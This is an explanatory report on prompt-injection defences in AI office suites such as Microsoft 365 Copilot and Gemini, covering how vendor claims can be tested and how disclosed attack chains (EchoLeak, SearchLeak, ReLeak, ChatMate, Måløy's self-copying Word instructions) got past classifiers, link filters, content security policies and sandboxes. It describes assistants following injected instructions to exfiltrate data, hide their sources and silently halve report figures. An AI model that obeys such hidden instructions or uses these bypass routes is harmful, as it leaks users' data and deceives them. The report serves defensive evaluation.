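# Independent testing and auditing of prompt-injection protection in AI office suites

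## What is prompt injection in an AI office suite, and what protection do vendors claim?

An AI office suite is a set of work programs (mail, documents, calendar, chat and file storage) with an AI assistant that can read their contents and sometimes take actions in them. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini in Google Workspace come built into their suites. Companies also connect outside assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to their mail and files. All of these assistants run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to text and that developers have trained to follow plain-language instructions.

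Prompt injection exploits that training. Someone gets text into the model's input, and the model treats it as an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

The type of prompt injection relevant to an office suite is indirect prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in content that the assistant reads on the user's behalf, such as an email, a shared file, a calendar invitation or a web page, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. Microsoft calls this a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). Microsoft (2025) notes that even a plain text file can carry the attack. An attacker can hide the instructions from human readers by using white text on a white background or non-printing characters.

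An employee may also type a prompt designed to get around the assistant's rules. Microsoft calls this a user prompt injection attack (UPIA), while Willison calls it jailbreaking and treats it as a separate problem. An employee who jailbreaks the assistant can still reach only what her own account can reach. Indirect injection makes her the victim, because it lets an outsider with no account use her access. The distinction matters for testing because a buyer who knows that a product resists jailbreaks still knows little about how it handles instructions hidden in email.

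### One request, step by step

When an employee asks Copilot in Outlook to summarise her unread mail, Copilot first collects material, a step that Microsoft calls grounding in its architecture documentation. It queries Microsoft Graph, the interface through which Microsoft's programs reach a customer's mail, chats, files and calendar. It uses the employee's own permissions, so it can fetch only what she could open herself.

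One of the unread messages is from a stranger. Anyone who knows her address can write to her, so inbound mail is an entry channel, a route by which an outsider's text reaches the assistant. The text can reach it even if she never opens the message. According to *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections*, an article in the independent administrators' guide Office 365 for IT Pros, Microsoft's search index includes hidden text from message bodies and attachments and makes it available to Copilot.

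Copilot then combines the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request and the retrieved messages, including the stranger's, into one text, which it gives to the model as input.

The model returns an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding program to do something, such as search again, draft a reply or change a calendar entry. Microsoft's training material for Copilot lists several operations on the model's output before the user sees it, including further queries to Graph, security and privacy reviews, and the generation of commands. The app then displays the answer, which can open an exit channel, a route for data to leave, because answers can contain links and images. To show an image, the browser has to request it from an address, and that address can carry data. If the stranger's instructions led the model to write the employee's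 secrets into the address of an image on the stranger's server, her browser would send the secrets to that server when it requested the image.

Models can follow a stranger's instructions, Willison explains, because all their input ends up in a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and they cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Database programmers prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives both together. A developer can write "do not obey anything in the following email" above the email, but that sentence is more text for the model to weigh along with the rest.

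The developer also cannot forbid retrieved text from influencing the output, because a useful summary of an email has to reflect what the email says. Microsoft makes a similar point, and counts an injection as a vulnerability only when the influence has a security consequence. It calls the risk of prompt injection inherent in how current models work. In its guidance on agents that run on a user's own computer, Microsoft concedes that these agents "can't reliably separate trusted content from hidden instructions".

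### Harms, and Willison's three conditions

Data theft is among the harms researchers report most. Microsoft lists several ways an attacker can extract data, including images, links the user has to click, tools that write to a public place, and covert channels, in which the attacker learns one bit at a time from whether the assistant called a tool. In 2025 Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a vulnerability that could let an attacker extract data from Copilot through an email (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

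The unauthorised actions an injection can cause depend on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can send mail could send phishing links to the user's colleagues, and the messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they would come from the user's own account. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer reported that injected text could tamper with content in Google Slides through Gemini. It also reported that Google regarded some of the outputs HiddenLayer had produced as intended behaviour, so a tester and a vendor may disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

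Prompt injection lasts longest when it poisons an assistant's memory. Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT now have memory that persists across conversations, as Microsoft explains, so one planted instruction can affect an assistant's later answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) quotes Microsoft's count of over 50 such prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and meant to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source. Those prompts arrived through a link the user clicked, not through inbound mail, and the companies wanted recommendations rather than secrets.

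Willison names three conditions for data theft: the assistant has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that could send data out. He argues that when all three hold, an attacker can easily steal the data, and that people who connect tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding this combination.

A mail assistant inherently meets two of the conditions, because a mailbox holds both private data and text from strangers. The remaining condition is a way to send data out. Willison has collected dozens of attacks on commercial products and observes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the attacker had used. Blocking these routes does not prevent harms that don't involve sending data out, such as a deleted calendar event, a falsified summary or a planted memory.

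### The protection layers and where they sit

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss any given instance. A deterministic defence uses ordinary code or a permission check to guarantee that a particular attack fails, whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but describes deterministic detection of indirect injection as an open research problem. Defences that try to recognise or resist an injection are therefore probabilistic, and the guarantees come from layers that limit what a successful injection can do.

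The earliest layer of protection filters mail before delivery. In July 2026 Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced prompt-injection protection in Defender for Office 365, the company's mail security product. The filter looks for email content that tries to manipulate AI assistants, classes it as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it, so the message never reaches the mailbox that Copilot reads. The protection is on by default, but only for customers with Defender's Plan 2 or the E5 licence. It entered public preview in July, and an update of 2 September moved the planned general release from early September to early October. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that customers could overlook shared mailboxes. Copilot can also read those to which the user has delegated access, and they receive outside mail too, so they would need the licence as well. A mail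 filter also doesn't stop injections that arrive by other routes, such as a web page.

Injection classifiers are smaller models, trained on known attacks, that sit between retrieval and the main model. Microsoft's is Prompt Shields. Microsoft claims that Copilot automatically blocks malicious user prompts and ignores compromised instructions in retrieved content once it has detected them, so the claim doesn't cover instructions it fails to detect. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a similar filter for Gemini that blocks the response, drops the offending item and answers from the rest, or lets everything through. According to Google's help page, users see a warning when Gemini finds a security risk in the content.

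Google also states in its 2025 post that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware. That figure describes Gmail's older defences and is not a detection rate for prompt injection. Willison distrusts detection rates, such as the 95% that some products promise, because in web security an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. How much a detection rate proves also depends on the attacks used to measure it.

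Other layers try to help the model itself tell the two kinds of text apart. Microsoft's technique, Spotlighting, has three modes:

- Delimiting puts a randomised marker before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking inserts a special character throughout it, for example between every two words.
- Encoding rewrites it in a scheme such as base64, which the model can decode but which looks nothing like the user's request.

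In each mode, the system prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions inside the marked text. Google's counterpart, "security thought reinforcement", surrounds the content with reminders to stick to the user's task. These measures make the model less likely to follow injected instructions, but they cannot guarantee that it won't, because it processes them as part of the same input as the injected text.

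To make the model itself more resistant, Google trained Gemini 2.5 on adversarial examples. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Adam Gavish of Google's generative AI security team describes an ongoing process for later models. He says Google catalogues new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates synthetic variants, and uses them to retrain its classifiers and harden Gemini. Google then simulates attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with a given defence on and off. This design is sensible and must produce the numbers a customer would want, but Gavish publishes none of them. The post's only percentage, a 75% boost to synthetic data generation, measures the productivity of the process rather than Gemini's resistance to attack.

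The controls on output are deterministic. Google states that its software identifies external image addresses in Gemini's answers and does not render them, which closes the image route described above. Gemini removes only those links that look suspicious, judged partly by Google's Safe Browsing service, and shows "suspicious link removed" in their place. The removal does not depend on the language model's behaviour, but it does require the address to be recognised as bad, so an attacker with a new, clean-looking domain may well be more likely to succeed. Microsoft says that it blocked image exfiltration deterministically after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a case, and that it took similar steps against "certain untrusted links".

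The browser can enforce a further limit through a content security policy, a website's list of the places from which the browser may load images and other material. The browser blocks everything else. This control is deterministic, but its protection depends on what the list allows, and it can work exactly as coded and still leave a gap that nobody foresaw. Microsoft had such a policy in place for Copilot, and Willison recounts that the EchoLeak researchers got past it through an approved Microsoft address that forwarded requests elsewhere.

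When an assistant writes and runs code, a sandbox (an environment with restricted access to everything around it) should contain the damage from a prompt injection. Microsoft states in its security documentation for Copilot that it prevents Copilot from running "unconstrained and unsandboxed code". This wording leaves open whether the sandbox can reach the internet, which determines whether code can send data out.

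Confirmation prompts pause the model's tool call until the user approves the action. Microsoft claims that Copilot requires a user to start or approve any privileged action and any action that could alter content or send it out, such as sending an email. Google says only that "certain actions" require confirmation and that a risky operation, such as deleting a calendar event, "may" trigger it. Gavish counts confirmation among the deterministic defences, together with central rules on which tool calls may follow one another. Code enforces the pause, but the user decides whether to approve the action. That user may have clicked "yes" many times that day and may not see from the dialogue box that a stranger's email prompted the action.

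Permissions and data loss prevention (DLP) rules limit what a hijacked Copilot can reach. Copilot works with the user's permissions, so an attacker who hijacks it has the same access as the user, which Microsoft presents as containment. This limits the damage if the user is a junior employee with carefully set file permissions, but much less if the user is an executive. Administrators can restrict access further with DLP rules that stop Copilot from using the content of files and emails with chosen sensitivity labels. According to Microsoft's documentation, these rules do not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and they do not scan files that a user uploads into a prompt.

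A newer DLP rule addresses the second of Willison's conditions, untrusted content. Microsoft's *MC1301714* (2026) describes the rule, which stops Copilot from referencing, summarising or otherwise using email from outside the organisation. It is off by default. Microsoft began the public preview in June 2026 and has since postponed general availability more than once, most recently on 6 November, when it moved the date to June 2027.

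The rule checks the sender's domain against the organization's own list of domains and does not examine the content, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains. It therefore works even on injections unlike any a classifier was trained on, and it applies to old messages as well as new ones. However, an assistant that cannot read mail from customers and suppliers is much less useful. If the rule checks only the sender's domain, a stranger's message would presumably count as internal mail once a colleague forwarded it.

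### Which claims can a tester check?

Neither vendor claims to have solved the problem. Gavish wrote in April 2026 that indirect prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a guide for organisations that build such systems, advises them to assume in their designs that some attacks will succeed, and warns that the probabilistic layers will sometimes block legitimate work. If some injections will succeed, the most useful claims are those about what happens after they do.

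Several of these claims are specific enough for one counterexample to refute them. Google's claim about images is the clearest, because a tester can get Gemini to include an image from a server the tester controls, then check whether the server receives a request. Microsoft's claim about approval is nearly as clear, since it is false if Copilot ever sends an email that no user started or approved. The rule on external mail is also easy to check. Office 365 for IT Pros describes the method, in which testers send themselves a distinctive message from an outside address and ask Copilot to find it.

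Microsoft's claim about its July 2026 mail filter is harder to test. A tester can send attack messages and count how many are quarantined, but Microsoft promises automatic quarantine only for "high confidence" threats, so a delivered attack does not contradict the claim. Other claims may well be true but are too vague for an outsider to disprove. Microsoft writes that it has removed "unnecessary" ways for data to leave Copilot, without listing the ones it considers necessary. Google writes that Gemini has become "significantly more adept" at disregarding injected instructions, but gives no baseline or rate.

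### Evaluation, audit and certificate

Buyers hear "evaluation", "audit" and "certificate" used almost interchangeably for outside assurance, but they mean different things. In an evaluation, someone tests whether the protection works by attacking the product and recording whether data gets out. In an audit, someone checks whether the vendor's claims are true and the protection is in force, for instance whether the image filter runs in every app and for every customer, and whether anyone has recently switched it off. A certificate attests that an organisation has met a stated standard, and its value here depends on whether the standard covers prompt injection.

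A good result in one does not guarantee a good result in the others. An auditor could confirm that the filter runs everywhere as described, even though an attacker can bypass it through a link. A product could also withstand every attack in an evaluation and still leak data at a customer whose administrator never turned on the relevant rule.

Microsoft's documentation describes one outside assessment, by Casaba Security, which Microsoft hired to test nine Copilot implementations for traditional software flaws and the ten main risks to language-model applications listed by the security foundation OWASP. Microsoft says it resolved the findings, and it lets customers download the assessment. This was an evaluation, so its results apply to the versions Casaba tested. Customers would need an audit to learn whether the fixes are still in force in the Copilot they use today.

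## What have outside researchers found when they tested these products?

Since 2025 outside researchers have repeatedly extracted company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, and they have found similar weaknesses in Google's Gemini. Nearly all of these findings come from vulnerability disclosures, in which a researcher finds a way past the protections, reports it privately to the vendor, usually waits for a fix, and then publishes an account. Most of the flaws below have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

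### EchoLeak, layer by layer

The best documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs, then Aim Security's research team and now part of Cato Networks, found it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), by the team's head, describes the attack step by step. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) turns Aim Labs' account into an academic case study with a timeline. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June.

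"Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though she does have to use Copilot. In Reddy and Gujral's threat model, the attacker has no account and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee who occasionally asks Copilot a work question.

For the attack to work, Copilot must first retrieve the attacker's email from the mailbox. Ravia assumed that Copilot, like many such systems, splits texts into chunks and retrieves those closest in meaning to the user's question. Aim Labs therefore sent one long email covering many ordinary office topics, so that a question about any of them could bring part of the email into the model's input.

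Microsoft's injection classifier should have stopped the email at that point, but Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia blames a shortage of good training data, since injections can use almost any topic, tone or language. He also acknowledges a more basic problem, which is that an email asking someone to gather information is normal and becomes an attack only when an assistant with access to the company's files carries out the request.

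Aim Labs next had to get past Copilot's link filter, which removed links to outside addresses from its answers. The filter should have blocked that route whatever the model wrote. But Markdown, the notation the model uses to format text, has more than one way to write a link, and the filter recognised only the usual one. Aim Labs now had an attack that worked if the victim clicked the link.

Using an image instead of a link removed the need for a click, because the browser loads images automatically. Markdown's syntax for the two is similar, and the filter had the same gap for both, so the browser would send the data as soon as it displayed the answer.

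The browser's content security policy at first blocked this because the attacker's server was not on Microsoft's list of approved addresses. Aim Labs then searched the list's nearly thirty entries for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service did so only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service did so without one. The browser sent its request to Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams server passed it on to the attacker with the secret in the address.

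Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the victim. But the email included an instruction not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed it. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

Some of the four layers mattered more than others. The attack would have failed if the classifier had caught the email or the link filter had covered every link notation. Closing the Teams gap in the content security policy would have stopped only the zero-click version, because the victim could still have clicked the link. The filter and the policy were both deterministic, but a buyer learns little from that label until someone has tested the rule's edge cases.

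None of the layers checked whether an email from outside the company was directing Copilot to the company's internal data, which Ravia considers the real warning sign and calls an "LLM Scope Violation". Reddy and Gujral therefore recommend separating outside text from internal text and making access depend on provenance. One of their suggestions, to wrap outside text in tags and tell the model not to obey it, is similar to Microsoft's Spotlighting, so it would be probabilistic too.

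Aim Labs knows of no administrator setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack, and customers had nothing to install afterwards. Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw of its kind in a major AI application. Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and his description fits the parts of the attack chain better. Aim Labs' contribution was to work patiently past every layer of protection in turn.

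### Approved addresses that pass data on

In June 2026 the data-security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, another chain that ended at the same layer. It starts when the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Text inside the link goes to Copilot's company-wide search, and Copilot treated that text as instructions as well as a search query. The instructions therefore reach Copilot through the search query rather than through an email it reads, although the victim didn't write them. Link-checking tools would be unlikely to flag a Microsoft address.

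Microsoft had a protection that turned dangerous formatting in Copilot's answers into harmless plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished the answer. The browser displays an answer piece by piece as it arrives, so it had already requested the image by then. Programmers call this a race condition. The content security policy allowed the request because it went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image search fetches any image address it receives. Bing's server then contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data.

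Varonis demonstrated an attack that stole an email's title, and titles often contain one-time login codes. The attack could also have reached meeting details and any file that Copilot had indexed for the victim. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) on its own servers and that administrators could not have patched or reconfigured the parts that failed.

The list of approved addresses in Ravia's account of EchoLeak included Bing. Anyone who read it in 2025 could have asked whether Bing, like Teams, would fetch an outside address. A year after Microsoft fixed the Teams route, Varonis found a similar route through Bing.

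On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs (formerly Aim Labs) published ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes all three. Each begins with an email that can stay unread in the inbox until an ordinary request leads Copilot to retrieve it. In the first chain (CVE-2026-124115), Copilot puts the data into an image address, the browser loads the image, and Bing forwards the data. *ReLeak* (Nexo Causal, 2026), a Portuguese summary of an article by the security news site BleepingComputer, gives the same sequence.

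Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, weeks after Varonis announced that SearchLeak was fixed. Microsoft may have fixed SearchLeak elsewhere, for instance by cleaning up answers before the browser displays them, and left Bing's fetching unchanged. That would stop SearchLeak, which needed all three of its bugs, but an attacker who found a different way in could still use Bing's fetching to get data out.

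ReLeak's second chain (CVE-2026-124132) doesn't use the browser. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and Microsoft's servers process such files in the background once they are in OneDrive or SharePoint. In Cato's tests, that processing sent confidential data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A content security policy can't prevent this because it only governs what the browser loads. A tester who monitored only the browser, and only during the conversation, would have missed the leak.

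Varonis also reported a flaw in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, in *CoSnitch* (2026). Unusually, the researchers found it by questioning Copilot, whose answers revealed its own weaknesses. According to the security site Breached.company (2026), one click on a link made Copilot run the attacker's prompt as soon as the page loaded, and the attacker could then take data from the victim's connected Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar accounts. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* adds that the attack poisoned Copilot's persistent memory.

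Varonis reported the CoSnitch flaw (CVE-2026-24301) in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Breached.company states that the flaw did not affect enterprise versions of Copilot, but Varonis describes data leaving enterprises. Both could be right if employees had connected accounts containing company data to their personal Copilot. Either way, CoSnitch is weak evidence about Microsoft 365 Copilot, because it has different protections from personal Copilot.

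### Code that was not supposed to reach the network

Copilot writes Python code and runs it in a sandbox to analyse a spreadsheet or produce a PDF. Two research teams escaped the sandbox in 2026.

The first was Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of the data-security company Rubrik. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that starts when a user asks Copilot about a malicious document. Hidden text in the document leads Copilot to run code. A safety layer is meant to reject code that appears to explore its surroundings, and it did so when Rubrik tried such code openly. But the layer checked only the code it could see. When Rubrik compressed the same code and presented the task as a harmless speed test, Copilot usually unpacked and ran it. In rare cases, Copilot inspected the unpacked code first and declined.

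From there the team gained full administrator rights inside the sandbox and then broke out to the machine that hosted it (CVE-2026-32193, severity 8.8 out of 10). This gave them a live connection to the victim's Copilot. An attacker could type a prompt, read the complete answer and decide what to ask next, with no further action from the victim. That is considerably more control than an EchoLeak attacker had, who needed to write all the instructions in advance and hope that something valuable came back. Lahav calls it the first public case of "Remote Prompt Execution", though he acknowledges that Reprompt, an earlier Varonis attack on Copilot Personal, worked on a closely related principle.

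The second escape is ReLeak's third chain (CVE-2026-78501), which started with an email. Cato broke the network isolation of Copilot's code interpreter and sent data directly out. According to Antipov, Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that these sandboxes have no incoming or outgoing network traffic.

Few vendor statements in this field are that definite. A researcher can test a promise of no network traffic by having code in the sandbox try to contact a server she controls. If the server receives anything, even once, the promise was false for that version of the product on that day. Cato got data out, so the promise was false for the version it tested.

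The two escapes have separate CVE numbers, and different teams found them within a few months of each other. Both teams crossed a boundary that Microsoft treated as closed, so it is harder to dismiss either escape as a freak accident. Microsoft has since fixed all three ReLeak flaws, so the isolation claim in its documentation may be true again. Customers cannot tell from the documentation, which contained the same claim while the isolation was broken. Custom assistants that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, and nobody has confirmed whether the flaw extended to them.

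### Word instructions that copy themselves

The researcher Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot falsify a report and then copy the same instructions into the finished file. No data leaves the company in this attack. The Hacker News describes his tests in detail.

In the first test, Måløy asked Copilot to draft a quarterly report. Copilot searched his OneDrive for material and chose a malicious market analysis from a different folder than the other sources. Copilot then halved every financial figure in the draft and added the attacker's full instructions at the end in small white text, without mentioning either change. The model can still read instructions hidden this way because Word removes colour and font size before sending it a document's text.

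For the second test, Måløy removed the original malicious document and asked for a second-quarter report, attaching only the falsified first-quarter one. Copilot again halved the figures and copied the instructions. The infection spreads only when someone drafts or edits with Copilot while an infected file is among the sources. In a company that bases each quarter's report on the last one, people will do that without an attacker persuading them to.

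Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft in early March 2026 and published it on 28 July, 144 days later. According to his timeline, Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and then deployed two mitigations. The first blocked the wording of his original prompt, and the second replaced the underlying model with the newer GPT-5.5. He reports that the full chain worked the next day on GPT-5.6 with modified instructions, and that attacks of this class still worked on the day he published.

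Microsoft's first mitigation blocked only one way of phrasing Måløy's attack. A customer who tested it with Måløy's original document would have seen the attack fail, and might reasonably have concluded that Microsoft had solved the problem. To learn whether a fix covers the whole class of attacks, a tester has to rewrite the attack and try again, as Måløy did. A vendor that calls a problem "fixed" may mean that it has blocked one phrasing or the whole class.

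Måløy argues that blocking particular wordings can never be enough, because a model has to process the attacker's text to decide whether it is malicious. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." This is a good argument against relying on classifiers and model training, but a weaker one against rules that look only at where content came from, such as Microsoft's rule that keeps external email away from Copilot. Måløy's second test gets around that kind of rule too, because an employee's own Copilot session produced the infected file, which makes it an internal document by origin. A rule based on origin would work only if a draft inherited the untrusted status of any source used to write it.

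Most of the output controls in the earlier cases do not apply here either. The attack needs no image, link or network access, so Copilot would still halve the figures even if Microsoft blocked every way of sending data out. Måløy recommends that users treat outside documents as untrusted and check what Copilot has written before they share it, but he does not think customers can fully solve the problem themselves.

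Microsoft says its classifiers help block such prompts but may not be available in every Copilot scenario. Neither Microsoft nor Måløy says whether the classifiers detect this document. The Hacker News found no CVE number or Microsoft advisory for the Word case.

### Google's Gemini

In 2024, HiddenLayer showed that injected text could tamper with Google Slides through Gemini. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair placed instructions in Google Calendar invitations. When the user later asked Gemini about her schedule, Gemini read the invitation and followed the instructions. The researchers got it to delete calendar events and operate smart-home devices in the user's house. The layer between the model's decision and the action failed, since Gemini called its tools for actions the user had not requested. Google responded with further defences, and now gives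 deleting a calendar event as an example of an operation that may require confirmation.

In December 2025, Noma Security published GeminiJack, a vulnerability in Gemini Enterprise, an assistant that searches a company's connected data, including Google Workspace. An outsider could plant instructions in a shared document, an invitation or an email. When any employee ran an ordinary search that brought up the planted text, Gemini put company data into an image address, and the browser sent it out. Google changed the product in response. GeminiJack shows that the route Aim Labs used against Microsoft also worked against a Google product, half a year after EchoLeak became public. It does not refute Google's claim that the Gemini built into Gmail and Docs never displays images from outside addresses, because Gemini Enterprise is a separate product.

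### The cases side by side

| Case and product | Finder | Entry channel | Layer that failed | Dates | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs | Email | Classifier, link filter, content security policy (Teams) | Reported Jan. 2025, fixed May, public 11 June | Ask Copilot a work question |
| Calendar invitations, Gemini | Nassi, Cohen and Yair | Invitation | Control over tool calls | Public Aug. 2025 | Ask about the calendar |
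| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise | Noma Security | Shared file, invitation or email | Control over images in answers | Public Dec. 2025 | Run a search |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Varonis | Link | Handling of the search text, clean-up of answers, content security policy (Bing) | Fixed by the time of publication, 15 June 2026 | Click once |
| Self-copying instructions, Copilot in Word | Håkon Måløy | Document | Classifier and model | Reported March 2026, two partial mitigations, public 28 July | Draft or edit with Copilot |
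| ChatMate, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Lahav and colleagues at Rubrik | Document | Code-safety layer, sandbox | Public 6 Aug. 2026 | Ask about the document |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Varonis | Link | Handling of text in the link | Reported Dec. 2025, fixed 18 Aug. 2026 | Click once |
| ReLeak, first chain, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cato AI Labs | Email | Content security policy (Bing) | All three chains: reported 29 July to 20 Aug. 2026, fixed 17 Sept. to 15 Nov., public 3 Dec. | Make an ordinary request |
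| ReLeak, second chain | Cato AI Labs | Email | Background file processing | As above | Make an ordinary request |
| ReLeak, third chain | Cato AI Labs | Email | Network isolation of the sandbox | As above | Make an ordinary request |

### What a disclosure proves

A disclosure proves that someone broke a particular version of a product in a particular way. The proof is good for most of the Microsoft cases, because the flaws have CVE numbers and Microsoft fixed them, and a vendor has little reason to confirm a weakness that doesn't exist. This confirmation matters more than it would for ordinary software, because nobody can repeat the experiment once Microsoft has changed Copilot on its own servers. Even Reddy and Gujral had to work from what Aim Labs had published. The Word case rests more heavily on the finder's own account.

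None of these cases gives an attack success rate. Aim Labs showed that one email could get past Microsoft's classifier, but not how many wordings it took to find one that worked. The table also doesn't show that classifiers never work, because people only write about the attacks that get past them. A classifier that stopped 99% of attempts would have the same published record as one that stopped none.

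Cato must have some of the missing numbers. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. This largely automated adaptive attack could easily record how many attempts failed, but Antipov's report doesn't include a count.

The table doesn't rank the vendors either, although most of its entries are about Copilot. Researchers choose targets that will bring attention or a reward from the vendor's bug bounty. Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that his team had spent about three months analyzing Copilot, which Fortune calls one of the most widely used AI assistants. A suite with no published flaws may be better protected, or researchers may not have spent as long testing it.

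Counting CVE numbers is no better as a measure. SearchLeak combined three bugs under one number, ReLeak has three numbers for three chains, and the Word case has none. Severity scores are also partly subjective. Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The score for ReLeak's sandbox escape rose from 7.4 to 8.6 when it was revised. These scores estimate how bad a flaw is, so a buyer can't use them to tell how often attacks succeed.

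A rising number of disclosures does not mean that the products are getting worse. Assistants have gained new abilities, such as creating files and running code, and each gave ReLeak another way to get data out. But searching for vulnerabilities also takes less effort than it did. Aim Labs spent months taking Copilot apart to find EchoLeak, and by 2026 the same team had AI agents to help it.

Most of the researchers who found these flaws sell security products, which affects how they describe their results more than whether the results are real. Ravia recommends Aim's own guardrails as protection against attacks like EchoLeak. He also writes that EchoLeak completely compromises the integrity of Copilot's data, but he demonstrates data theft. Måløy's attack does damage integrity, because it changes the figures.

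The published accounts report no criminal use of any of the Microsoft flaws. Microsoft told reporters it had found no evidence of anyone exploiting EchoLeak, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft "confirmed that no customers were affected." Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak when it published, and Varonis presented SearchLeak only as a demonstration.

These statements are reassuring if an attack would have left traces and someone looked for them. Microsoft can search its servers for requests that match a reported attack, and probably no one else can. Customers cannot tell from its statements what it searched or how far back. They would have had trouble noticing an attack themselves, because EchoLeak kept the malicious email out of Copilot's references and Copilot's audit log had a gap in 2025. The absence of known victims is therefore some evidence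 that attackers weren't using these flaws widely, but much weaker evidence that nobody used them.

Between June 2025 and December 2026, three published attack chains sent data out through Microsoft services on the list of addresses approved by Copilot's content security policy, first Teams and then Bing twice. The repetition suggests that Microsoft was closing individual routes without checking the rest of the list, or that its checks missed some. Varonis advises security teams to treat any approved address whose server fetches other addresses on request as a possible way for data to leave. Outside testers could check the whole list for such addresses, since the browser receives it with the page.

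## What does a published attack success rate prove?

An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. None of the disclosures of 2025 and 2026 includes one. Researchers and vendors have published many rates elsewhere, but mostly for models and coding tools rather than office suites. For one product, rates of 0% and 80% appeared in the same month. Much of the variation comes from which attacks the testers used, how often they tried each one, what they counted as success, which protection layers they switched on, and whether they tested a model or a whole product.

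### One contest, several rates

The test closest to an office suite is *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a contest against a simulated mail assistant, organised mainly by Microsoft researchers. Participants tried to write emails that would make the assistant send a message to an outside address while it summarised a user's mail or answered her question. In one of the four scenarios, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

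Participants faced one of several defences, or all of them together. These included Spotlighting and Microsoft's injection classifier, both of which Microsoft also offers for real products. They also included TaskTracker, which looks inside the model for signs that its task has changed, and an LLM judge, a language model prompted to flag injections. The organisers explained how each defence worked and told participants after every submission which steps had succeeded, so the attacks were adaptive. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts.

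About 371,000 of those attempts came in the first phase. About 3,000 of them succeeded fully, meaning the assistant retrieved the email, no detector flagged it, and the assistant called its mail tool with the right address and content. That is an attack success rate of 0.8%. The rate would be about 11% if it counted every email that made the assistant call the mail tool, flagged or not.

Even the stricter rate is a poor measure of how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. A team that breaks a defence on its 200th attempt adds 199 failures and only one success to the average. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report the share of teams that eventually succeeded. The table gives this share for the profit-forecast scenario with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model. The last column covers both models used in the contest and gives the average number of attempts that successful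 teams made before their first success.

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 55 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 165 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 535 |
| All together | 17% | not reported |

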